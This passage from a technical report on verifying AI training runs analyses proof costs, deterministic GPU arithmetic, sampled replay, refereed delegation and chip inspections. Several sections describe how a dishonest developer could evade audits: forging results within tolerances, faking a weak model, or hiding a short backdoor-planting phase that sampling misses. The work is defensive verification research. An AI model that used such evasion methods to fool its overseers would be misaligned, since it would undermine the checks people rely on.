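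Meta's run took 26 million GPU-hours, or just under 3,000 GPU-years. The proof would therefore take about 97 times as much GPU time as the training, and would occupy the full cluster of 16,384 GPUs for almost 18 years. At about $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rental price used in Solberg's estimates, the proof would cost $6.3 billion.

The same calculation with other starting points gives very different answers:

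| Starting measurement | Seconds per billion parameters per token | Factor for backward pass | GPU-years per step | GPU-years for the run | Multiple of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, four sequences together | 0.00048 | 3 | 0.30 | 290,000 | 97 |
| Sable, one sequence | 0.00069 | 3 | 0.43 | 410,000 | 140 |
| VeriLoRA 7B, timed by Xia and colleagues | 0.018 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.5 million | 1,200 |
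| zkLLM 13B, published time | 0.030 | 3 | 18 | 18 million | 6,100 |
| zkDL, counting an image as a token | Up to 1.6 | 1 | Up to 320 | Up to 310 million | Up to 105,000 |

The lower rows describe older provers on older or unstated GPUs, and zkDL spreads its fixed overhead over a tiny model. The VeriLoRA row also leaves out the gradients of the original weights. The Sable rows are the most relevant to anyone building a training prover today, but they rest on several assumptions.

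This estimate assumes that the rate holds for a model twelve times as large as the largest one Solberg timed. That assumption is probably pessimistic, since wider layers have fewer outputs to round per weight. Sequences would have to stay near 4,096 tokens, because Sable takes 1.6 times as long per token at 16,384. The factor of three is a guess. The number of values per token suggests a factor nearer two, but wider numbers and the derivatives of softmax raise it. The estimate leaves out I/O between machines, recursion and the proof that the data came from a committed set. It also relies on the Solberg cost model's assumption that one RTX PRO 6000 is equivalent to one H100.

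The calculation also assumes that Meta would have trained in the prover's integer arithmetic. If this had slowed training by a factor of about 1.8, the slowdown of Sable's integer server, the run would have taken about 120 days instead of 67, not counting the time needed for proving. It is unknown whether the model would have learned as well.

The new commitments at every step add little to the total proving time. If the gradient, Adam's averages and the new weight require 20 committed values and 20 lookups per weight, they would take about 51 GPU-minutes per step for 405 billion weights at the unit times in Solberg's cost model, compared with 2,600 GPU-hours for the tokens. Even elliptic-curve commitments would take only 14 to 16 GPU-hours at the 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters measured in *zkLLMPoT*.

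With a small batch, the weights take longer to prove than the tokens. For a full update to a 7-billion-parameter model on a single text of 2,048 tokens, the same assumptions give 53 seconds for the weights and about 21 for the tokens. Elliptic-curve commitments to the new weights would take around 15 minutes. Experiments with one text per step are therefore a poor guide to the cost of pre-training, where the cost of proving the weights is spread over millions of tokens in each update.

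In 2025 Baker and colleagues estimated a far higher overhead of about 500,000 times, which would mean 1.5 billion GPU-years for the Llama run. The zkDL row comes within a factor of five of this estimate, so a number of that size is understandable when starting from full updates to small networks. The 2026 inference results refute it as a figure for proving inference, where the measured ratios are below 100 against the teams' own baselines. They also weaken it considerably for training, though that evidence is indirect. To reach 500,000, the backward pass, the optimizer and the wider numbers would together have to multiply the proof's computation in the top row by another 5,000, after accounting for the factor of three, and nothing in the operation counts suggests an increase that large.

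Even at 97 times the GPU time of training, proving every step of a frontier run is infeasible. Proving one step in every thousand would take about 290 GPU-years, a tenth of the GPU time of the run itself. Later designs therefore prove or replay only a sample of steps.

### Proving the result instead of the steps

*zkLLMPoT* proves how well the trained model performs instead of proving the training steps. An auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable values. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then proves the committed model's loss on those texts. The proof covers one forward pass, so the computation it requires does not depend on the number of training steps.

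Proving the covered operations for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Softmax accounts for 56 to 64 percent of the proving time in the smaller models. Verification takes less than half a second. These times are sums of individual benchmarks run on synthetic data, and they exclude the one-off commitment to the weights.

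The largest model tested had 104 times as many parameters as the smallest, but proving took only 8.3 times as long. A proof for a model with 405 billion parameters would take about ten minutes if that trend continued, or a little over an hour if proving time grew in proportion to size. A serious audit would need many texts, and proving a thousand of them would take about 36 GPU-hours at 13 billion parameters. A newer prover would presumably be much faster, since the task is just inference with a loss calculation at the end. At FlashProve's rate, the time per text at 13 billion parameters would fall from 131 seconds to about four.

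Such a proof can support a claim that fine-tuning worked. *zkLLMPoT* cites experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The proof's fixed-point arithmetic is easily precise enough to detect that difference. The developer can also commit to an earlier checkpoint and prove that the later one does better.

The proof cannot show how the weights were produced, because the proved statement leaves out the backward pass, the optimizer and the training data. A developer who had copied the weights from a competitor, trained on forbidden data or used ten times the declared computing power would pass the same test. A model with a hidden behavior would also pass, unless one of the auditor's texts happened to trigger it.

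The method is also better at showing that a model is good than that it is weak. A developer would find it hard to fake a low loss on texts it had not seen, but could easily fake a high loss by committing to a deliberately damaged copy and keeping the real model elsewhere. Under an agreement that limits how much computing power a country may use for training, the inspected party would want its model to look weak, and an outcome proof would let it fake that result.

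## Experiments on making training reproducible bit for bit

Repeating a training step takes far less GPU time than proving it. Checking the repeat against the record is simplest if an honest repeat gives exactly the same bits, because the Verifier then only has to compare hashes. But a hash changes completely when one bit changes, so without bit-exact determinism a mismatch could mean either fraud or ordinary rounding differences.

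Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10⁸, 10⁻⁶ and −10⁸ in 32-bit floating point. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ leaves it unchanged, and (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ is 0. If the two large numbers are added first, they cancel and the result is 10⁻⁶.

Most differences affect only the last digits, but rounding to a coarser number format can magnify them. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, about 13.162813, and 0.2 in two different orders. The two 32-bit totals are almost identical, but they are very close to the midpoint between two 16-bit numbers, so one rounds to 23.375 and the other to 23.390625.

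### Where the order changes

A GPU divides a large sum among many processors. With atomic additions, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on timing. FlashAttention, the most common program for computing attention, uses atomic additions in its backward pass. When Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times, the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. It averaged 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for causal attention, the kind used in language models, where each token attends only to earlier ones.

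In inference, changes in batch size are a bigger problem than atomic additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeats one matrix product 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits every time. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that a forward pass usually contains no atomic additions, and that replies vary because the batch size changes with the server's load. The GPU's programs, called kernels, split long sums into more or fewer pieces depending on the batch size.

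When several GPUs add up their partial results, the order depends on the communication method. GPU models also differ in their caches and number of processors, so they divide the same sum differently. They can even generate different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues found that the output of one PyTorch function matched across five GPU models only for up to 40,960 values, and that beyond that size one GPU model after another began to deviate.

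### Making inference independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the lab's slowdown was 61.5 percent and describes how SGLang's developers added the kernels to their serving program. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one H200 GPU, SGLang's deterministic mode took 34 percent longer on average with two attention programs and 45 to 55 percent longer with a third. The workloads probably differed from the lab's, so the improvement from 61.5 to 34 percent is only approximate.

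The kernels do this by fixing the size of the pieces. With the size set to 2,048 tokens, SGLang always splits attention over 6,000 tokens into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904, even when smaller pieces would keep more of the GPU busy. In 50 trials with prompts of varying length, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while deterministic mode produced one.

In September 2025 this worked only for dense models, and only when at most two GPUs shared each layer. The order of addition matters with more than two GPUs, but two GPUs need only one addition, and a + b always equals b + a. LMSYS aimed to reduce the slowdown to under 20 percent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging. A provider that wants outsiders to be able to check any reply by regenerating it would have to accept the slowdown on every request.

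### Deterministic attention for training

Training avoids the batch-size problem because the developer fixes the batches in advance. According to Qiang and colleagues, matrix products are easy to make deterministic in training, since a large batch gives every processor enough separate outputs to compute without splitting any sum. The main slowdown comes from making the backward pass of attention deterministic.

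During the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, each processor handles one block of keys and values and computes that block's contribution to the gradient of every query. In deterministic mode, the processors add these contributions in a fixed order, so a processor that finishes early has to wait. This reduces the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9 percent.

Much of the waiting occurs because all the processors start with the same block of queries, so DASH staggers their starting points. With four processors and four blocks, the first processor works through blocks 0, 1, 2, 3, the second through 1, 2, 3, 0, and so on. At any moment the processors are adding to different blocks, so none of them waits, and the order of additions within each block is still fixed. For causal attention, where some processors have much less work than others, DASH pairs blocks that need a lot of work with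 blocks that need little.

In theory, the best schedule almost halves the time for causal attention. In tests on H800 GPUs, DASH sped up the deterministic backward pass by a factor of at most 1.28. The theoretically best schedule needs about ten more registers per thread, which can be more than the chip has, so a simpler schedule that processes the query blocks in reverse order was sometimes faster. For the combined forward and backward passes of a complete transformer block in three language models, the gain over the existing deterministic mode was 2 to 10 percent. If the largest gain applied where determinism reduced speed by 37.9 percent, attention's backward pass would run at only 79 percent of its nondeterministic speed.

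### A 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s

A whole training step slows down much less, because attention's backward pass is only part of the step. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measured the slowdown of the whole step for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The model was trained with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU processes its own texts and stores only a share of the weights.

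| Text length | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Fixing the matrix products accounted for about 0.8 percentage points, communication for almost nothing, and attention for the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that deterministic mode slows attention's backward pass by 23 to 82 percent, depending on the text length. They give no separate timings, but the figure is consistent with the table. At 8,192 tokens, attention added about 83 milliseconds, so an 82 percent slowdown implies that its backward pass normally takes about 101 milliseconds, or 9 percent of the step.

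The 8.2 percent slowdown may be too high an estimate for a much larger model. In sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for about 14 percent of the arithmetic in a 7-billion-parameter Llama but about 4 percent in Llama 3.1 405B, whose layers are four times as wide. If the slowdown from attention shrinks in proportion to that share, it would be about 2 percent instead of 7.4 percent. A slowdown in the measured range of 1.6 to 8.2 percent would have lengthened Meta's 67-day run by between one and five and a half days.

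However, a model of that size also needs tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs. The GPUs must then add up their partial results several times per layer, in an operation called all-reduce. Inside a server, the fast setting for this operation was deterministic only up to 128 MB. The two deterministic settings reduced bandwidth by 64 and 89 percent.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even the better setting could add 6 to 10 percent to the step time. They argue that the effect is likely to be small because GPUs can communicate while they compute. Their example is a 100 MB message that takes 0.6 milliseconds, but the problem doesn't arise with messages that small. In Llama 3.1 405B, the output of one layer for 8,192 tokens takes up 268 MB. Sending it at the deterministic speed takes 1.6 milliseconds instead of 0.6, so four such operations per layer add about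 4 milliseconds. Eight GPUs at Meta's reported speed need about 49 milliseconds for one layer's forward and backward pass, so the slowdown would be about 8 percent if none of the communication overlaps with computation.

A custom kernel could probably avoid most of this, because the number of GPUs and the size of the messages never change during a run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose one but have not tested it. All-reduce between two servers was already deterministic at every size they tried, from 32 to 1,024 MB.

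### Matching results across different GPU models

Fixing the order of operations on one GPU model helps only a Verifier who has the same GPU model. A government may not want to rely on the Prover's supplier, and the chips used in a run from several years ago may be hard to find.

One solution is to make every GPU model add in the same order. Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of untrusted GPUs, does this with RepOps, a library of operations with a fixed order of additions. The Prover need not record anything extra. Tensor cores are an obstacle because each chip design has its own built-in order of additions and rounding rules, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, and software cannot change them. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its tensor cores,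 so a library that avoided the tensor cores could slow matrix products by a factor of about 15.

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU keep its own order of operations and correct the differences afterwards. Both parties compute with 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. This removes nearly all differences, except where two almost equal values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

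Suppose the parties round to whole numbers. The Prover's GPU computes 2.4999 and rounds down to 2, while the Verifier's computes 2.5001 and would round up to 3. The Prover records "down" in a log, and the Verifier follows the log and also rounds down to 2. But if the Prover computes 2.0001 and the Verifier 1.9999, both values already round to 2, and a recorded "down" would make the Verifier round to 1. The Prover therefore records a direction only when its value is more than a set distance from the rounded result, and otherwise records "ignore".

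The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU models when training ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the Prover | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the Verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
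| Corrections the Verifier made | About 25 | About 21 |

These times probably understate the slowdown relative to normal training. The GPT-2 step processes only 512 tokens, which would take the slower GPUs about 0.03 seconds in 32-bit arithmetic at their rated speed. The 8-second baseline presumably already uses 64-bit numbers, which those GPUs process far more slowly.

Storage makes the method impractical for a frontier run. If the log grows with the number of layers times their width, the GPT-2 figures imply about 140 terabytes for each six-second step of Llama 3.1 405B. This is probably an overestimate, because GPT-2's vocabulary is large for its size, but even a tenth of that would be 14 exabytes over a million steps. The Verifier uses fewer than one in ten million of the recorded entries. The log could therefore be tiny if the Prover could predict which entries the Verifier will use,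 but nobody has shown how to do this.

Coarser rounding also reduces the need for a log because slightly different results are less likely to fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With five or six fewer bits, the Verifier made no corrections in either task, and the loss barely changed. However, a frontier run has far more values per step, and one uncorrected difference changes every later hash.

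A dishonest Prover can use the log to gain some control over the final model. If it knows which GPU the Verifier will use and finds *n* places where that GPU and its own would round differently, it can choose among 2ⁿ models that all pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since all these models still come from the agreed data and settings. Their argument is plausible, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

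Integer arithmetic would avoid the problem, as it does in Solberg's inference server, with the loss of accuracy already described. H100s can multiply 8-bit integers and keep exact 32-bit totals, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained entirely this way.

### Accepting results within a tolerance

A Verifier who cannot get an exact match can accept any result close enough to the record. For example, in proof of learning, a scheme from 2021, the Prover saves the weights at intervals. The Verifier repeats the training between two saved points and measures how far the resulting weights are from the Prover's.

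The tolerance can come from theory or from measurement. The theoretical limit on the rounding error in a sum of *n* products is about *n* · *u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is the largest relative error of one operation. For 16,384 products in 32-bit arithmetic, *n* · *u* is about 0.1 percent. But rounding errors partly cancel, so the typical error is closer to √*n* · *u*, which is 128 times smaller. A Verifier who uses the theoretical limit never rejects honest work, but lets a dishonest Prover introduce errors 128 times as large as the typical rounding error.

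Measured tolerances are tighter. Srivastava and colleagues chose the thresholds for their logs by running each type of layer on pairs of different GPUs with many random inputs and recording where the rounded results differed. Results differed more for convolutions than for normalization layers, so they gave each type its own threshold. These thresholds are only reliable for the GPUs and inputs tested, so an honest Prover with a newer chip could fail the check.

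Differences also grow during training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose each step adds a new difference of size δ and increases the existing difference by 1 percent. After 1,000 steps, the total is about two million times δ, compared with 1,000 times δ if nothing amplified it. Adam can amplify differences strongly because it divides each update by the typical size of the gradient. Early in training, if rounding flips the sign of a tiny gradient, two honest runs may change that weight by similar amounts in opposite directions. The Verifier therefore has to keep the repeated stretches short or accept a large tolerance.

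In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the final weights of two runs were a distance of 1.1 apart when the runs used different GPU models, and 133 apart when they used the data in a different order. A verifier with a tolerance of 2 or 3 would therefore have accepted a change of hardware and still caught an honest run on wrongly ordered data.

Catching a Prover who deliberately cheats within the tolerance is much harder. Ordinary rounding errors point in random directions, so after a million steps they typically add up to about 1,000 times the error of one step. A Prover who pushes in the same direction every time can move the weights a million times as far as one such error. The Verifier would not notice, because each check starts from the Prover's own saved weights. Srivastava and colleagues cite two later papers showing that a Prover can exploit the tolerance to forge proofs of learning.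 This seems a strong reason to use exact determinism, which adds only a few percent to a step when the Prover and Verifier have the same hardware.

### From eight GPUs to sixteen thousand

Eight GPUs inside one server use few of the connections and communication methods that a frontier run needs. The published step times don't cover tensor parallelism or training across servers. The best evidence from larger clusters is indirect. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that DASH's average gain of about 5 percent matches their internal experience on thousands of GPUs. This suggests that ByteDance already trains deterministically at that scale, but Qiang and colleagues don't report how often repeated runs matched.

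A short test can also miss rare faults. If 1,000 steps on eight GPUs repeat without a mismatch, the result is still statistically compatible with one mismatch per 2,700 single-GPU steps. At that rate, Meta's run of about 16 billion single-GPU steps would have contained millions of mismatches.

A Verifier with a smaller cluster has to reproduce the order in which the original machines combined their gradients. If the Prover continues with a different number of GPUs after a failure, that order changes, and the training transcript has to record the change.

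Deterministic software cannot prevent silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the rate at one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, citing two papers from 2021. Those papers studied CPUs, so the rate for GPUs is very uncertain. Meta's report on Llama 3 attributes six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but Meta could count only the errors its engineers noticed.

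At the higher rates, the Llama run would have had 260 to 2,600 such errors. Eight GPUs would take between 52 days and 17 months to produce one, so a brief experiment would almost certainly have none. On the full cluster, the first would occur within about six hours, and every later weight could differ from what an error-free repeat would give. A Verifier therefore has to restart from the Prover's checkpoints instead of repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights.

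The steps with these errors would still fail the check, even though the Prover was honest. If the Verifier forgave one failed step in 400 for this reason, the Prover could falsify more than 2,400 of the run's 975,000 steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing random hardware errors from deliberate ones as an open problem. To avoid these failures, the Prover could repeat each step on other GPUs before committing to it and redo any step whose results did not match, but this would double the computation for the run.

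## Re-executing a random sample of a training run

A Verifier who can reproduce training steps exactly does not have to repeat the whole run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI developers keep a training transcript and that a Verifier repeat only a few segments of the run, as in proof of learning.

The Prover divides the run into segments by saving checkpoints at regular intervals. It commits to the checkpoints, data order, random seeds and settings. The Verifier then picks segments at random. For each one, it loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the recorded data to the end of the segment, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the next saved checkpoint.

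*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning in which checkpoints hold the weights, Adam's averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, an honest replay can give a different result. The segments must also be continuous, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a check that each record starts from the weights and optimizer state with which the previous one ended.

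The Verifier has to draw the sample after the Prover commits to a record of the run, because a Prover who knew the sample could falsify everything else. The draw also can't depend only on a hash of the record, because the Prover could then privately alter the record until its hash selected a sample that missed the cheating. If a sample misses the cheating 5 percent of the time, this would take about 20 attempts on average. ReplayAudit's design therefore combines the record's hash with a random number that a public service publishes after the Prover has sealed the record.

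### How many segments to replay

Suppose a fraction q of the segments is false. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − q, and s independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − q)ˢ. The Verifier therefore detects the cheating with probability

1 − (1 − q)ˢ.

For q = 1 percent, 299 draws give 95 percent detection, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. In general, the Verifier needs about 3/q draws, however long the run is. For a run of 10,000 segments:

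| False segments | Draws for 95% detection | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 (1%) | 299 | 3% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 30% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 | 95% |

The formula allows the Verifier to draw the same segment twice. This makes little difference in the first two rows, but avoiding repeats would reduce 2,995 draws to about 2,590. The last row already assumes no repeats, since the formula would give almost 30,000 draws from 10,000 segments.

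If the Llama run had 10,000 segments, each would cover about 98 steps, or ten minutes on the full cluster. Replaying 299 of them would take about 780,000 GPU-hours and cost around $1.9 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested sampled replay on small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The measurements roughly matched the formula for runs containing fabricated segments. The paper also tested detectors that look for cheating in gradient statistics without repeating any training. This worked against strong tampering, such as flipping the sign of many gradients, but none of the detectors could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics. Replay caught these fabricated runs because training on the recorded data did not produce the recorded weights.

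SciCheck draws its sample one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, so that the Prover can delete most checkpoints early. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the check if the total number of draws is fixed. A Prover who counts the draws would know when none remain and could cheat freely from then on.

### One short hidden phase

The number of replays needed depends on the smallest violation that matters. A Prover who skips a tenth of the training to save money is easy to catch, but one who plants a hidden behavior may need only a few hundred steps to do so. If those steps all fall within one of 10,000 segments, 299 replays have only a 3 percent chance of finding them.

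The false segment changes every later weight, but each later segment still passes the Verifier's check because it follows correctly from the altered weights it starts with. Xia and colleagues therefore distinguish the steps that violate the rules from the many more steps that the violation affects.

A small chance of detection may still deter a Prover who plans to cheat repeatedly. With one false segment in each of 20 runs, 299 replays per run would have about a 46 percent chance of catching at least one. But a government that needs to cheat only once might accept the 3 percent risk of detection in a single run.

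The Verifier can improve its chance of catching a false segment by sampling suspicious segments more often. Suppose 100 of 10,000 segments are false, and 60 of those are among the 1,000 that look most unusual. Then 49 draws from the unusual group have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment, while draws from the whole run would need to number 299 for the same chance. If only 7 of the false segments are in the unusual group, 49 draws from it find one 29 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for 49 draws from the whole run.

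ReplayAudit ranks steps by changes in the loss and by the size of each weight update, then draws part of the sample from the top-ranked group and the rest from the other steps. In fine-tuning runs of 200 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, targeted sampling cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent for two kinds of learning-rate cheating. For skipped updates that all fell outside the top group, targeted sampling made the audit 38 percent slower.

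Those savings are optimistic, because Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes knowing which steps were false. A dishonest Prover could also report smooth figures, since it supplies the figures that determine the ranking. Replay would expose false figures only in the segments the Verifier draws. Targeting therefore helps against careless cheating, but a Verifier facing a capable government should probably rely on the uniform sample.

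Replay shows only that the record is true. A Prover who trained on forbidden data and recorded it honestly would pass, so the Verifier also has to check the recorded data and code against the rules. This check requires no retraining and can cover the whole record. It can still miss material designed to look harmless, which is part of the unsolved problem that Baker and colleagues describe.

### What sampling costs

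The total overhead, as a fraction of the original computation, is

f · c + F,

where f is the fraction of the run that the Verifier samples, c is the cost of checking a unit of work divided by the cost of doing it, and F is the fixed cost of logging and determinism. For replay on the same hardware, c is close to 1, so sampling 3 percent of the run adds about 3 percent. Determinism added 1.6 to 8.2 percent in the eight-GPU experiment, before any logging, so the fixed costs may well exceed the cost of the replays. The fixed costs also slow down training, while the Verifier can run the replays later on other machines.

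For proofs, c is much larger. It is typically about 80 in FlashProve's results for inference, and is estimated at about 1,000 for training, based on VeriLoRA. At these ratios, proving 3 percent of the run would take 2.4 and 30 times as much computation as the run itself, respectively.

Shorter segments greatly reduce this computation. The required number of draws depends on q, so 299 draws still suffice if each segment is a single step and 1 percent of all steps are false. The Verifier then checks 299 of the 975,000 steps.

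| Method | Cost ratio c | 299 segments of 98 steps | 299 single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1 | 3% of the run | 0.03% |
| Proof | 80 | 240% | 2.5% |
| Proof | 1,000 | 3,000% | 31% |

The Prover need not store a checkpoint for every step if it commits to a hash of the state after each one. When the Verifier draws a step, the Prover can start from the nearest earlier checkpoint and recompute the state just before that step. With a checkpoint every 98 steps, recomputing the states for 299 draws would take about 1.5 percent of the original run's compute, on the Prover's own cluster. But hashing the full state after every step adds to F.

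Replaying single steps is also no worse than replaying whole segments for catching scattered cheating. If 100 false steps each lie in a different 98-step segment, replaying 3 percent of the run by either method finds at least one about 95 percent of the time. Longer segments mainly reduce hashing and storage.

### Refereed delegation

A Verifier who must catch a single false step can have a second party repeat the entire run. In the cost formula, f and c are then both about 1, so the overhead is at least 100 percent. If the results differ, someone still has to determine which party is wrong, preferably without a third run.

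*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes an efficient way to do this, called refereed delegation. A client gives the same job to two providers. If their final hashes differ, a referee with little computing power asks each provider for the hashes of its intermediate checkpoints and finds the first interval in which the hashes differ. Both providers rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until only one step remains. With 100 checkpoints at each level, a dispute over the 975,000 steps of the Llama run would narrow to about 9,750 steps, then 98, then one.

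With 100 checkpoints per level, each provider reruns about 1/100 + 1/100² + … of the job, or just over 1 percent. With 20 checkpoints per level, it reruns a little over 5 percent but stores fewer checkpoints.

The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix product. Each provider lists every operation in the disputed step with the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first entry that differs:

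- If the providers list different operations, the referee compares both with the agreed model.
- If the inputs differ, the referee asks for a Merkle proof of where they came from.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee performs the operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Unlike sampling, this method catches even one false step, as long as at least one provider is honest. If both providers submit the same false result, the client sees no dispute and accepts it. Rival governments seem unlikely to collude, but neither would willingly give the other the weights and data needed to repeat the run.

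Srivastava and colleagues tested a similar procedure, in which an auditor repeats the full training and a binary search finds the first disagreement. For the image network VGG-11, training and auditing took 6 seconds per step, while they give Kaizen's proving time as 22 minutes. Repeating the work was about 220 times as fast as proving it, but Kaizen's proof lets the Prover keep the weights secret.

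The search for a single disputed operation could also protect an honest Prover in a sampled audit. If a hostile Verifier falsely reported a mismatch to accuse a rival of cheating, the two sides could narrow the dispute to one operation and let a third country check it. That country might not need a GPU, because Hawkeye, a 2026 system that Xia and colleagues cite, exactly reproduces matrix multiplications from NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. The third country would still see a small part of the model's data.

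### Trusted hardware and secrets

Sampled replay under an international agreement requires a computer that neither side can use to cheat or spy, because the Prover could fake the result if it owned the computer, and the Verifier could copy the weights if it did. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later, the Prover loads the real data and weights into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports whether the results match.

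In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of partial re-running as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop, and the trusted data center one to six. They expect that a government may guard its model weights as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. As partial substitutes for more secure chips, they suggest limiting how much data can leave the data center and employing on-site staff with little outside contact.

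The cluster could be fairly small. The weights, gradients and optimizer values for a model of Llama's size take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 81 H100s before counting any intermediate values. At Meta's speed per GPU, a cluster of 256 GPUs could replay 299 single steps in about 31 hours, but would need more than four months to replay 299 segments of 98 steps. Both estimates assume that 256 GPUs can reproduce the order in which the original 16,384 GPUs added numbers, which nobody has shown at this scale.

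A zero-knowledge proof of each sampled step would remove the need for a trusted cluster. At a ratio of 80, a government that refuses to let its weights leave its own data center might accept the 2.5 percent overhead. However, no one appears to have produced such a proof of a full update for a large language model yet. ReplayAudit, by contrast, worked on a 7-billion-parameter model, where it rejected a false report of an update's size. In separate experiments, 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave identical results when rerun. But ReplayAudit's auditor sees the model and the data, which a company might allow for a customer's fine-tuning job but would be very unlikely to allow for its most valuable model.

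### Undeclared work

Replay cannot reveal undeclared training. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which the Prover shows that its declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden run.

The totals are hard to reconcile because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The Verifier has to determine whether the difference was repeated work or a hidden job.

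Replay can show how long a declared step should take. If the Prover claims seven seconds per step and the same setup needs only six, one seventh of the cluster's time is unexplained. Over 975,000 steps, this adds up to more than 11 days on the full cluster. A Prover could evade this check by declaring inefficient code that takes seven seconds when replayed, so the Verifier also needs an independent estimate of how fast the job could run. Baker and colleagues list such estimates as an open research problem.

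A Prover could also split one large run into several small ones and declare each as a separate model. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. The Verifier could then regenerate those weights and detect a run that instead started from an earlier run's final weights.

To find runs that the Prover doesn't declare, Shavit samples chips instead of segments. Each chip's firmware saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. Inspectors then visit randomly chosen chips, and the Prover must produce a training transcript that explains every hash they find. The calculation is essentially the same as for segments, with q as the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run and still hold evidence of it.

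One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three times the size of Llama's. Spread over a year, it would occupy about 4,000 H100s at their full rated speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, those 4,000 are 4 percent of the total, and about 95 percent of them would have saved a hash within a 30-day period. About 60 inspections a year would then have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip that had saved a hash. For an owner with 10 million chips, the number of inspections rises to about 6,000. If the chips ran at 41 percent of peak speed, as Meta's did, the run would need more of them and be easier to find.

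Unlike replay, inspecting chips requires the Verifier to have a complete register of chips, firmware that the owner cannot disable, and inspectors who can recognize tampering. According to Shavit, many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Data centers also run other work on the same chips, such as climate models. Because this work cannot be reliably told apart from AI training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging.

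## Cheap statistical checks of inference

Replaying a training step takes about as long as the original step, but checking a chatbot's reply takes less time than generating it. The server has to generate tokens one at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory for each one. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can run the prompt and reply through the model in one parallel pass. That pass produces the activations and logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) at every position.

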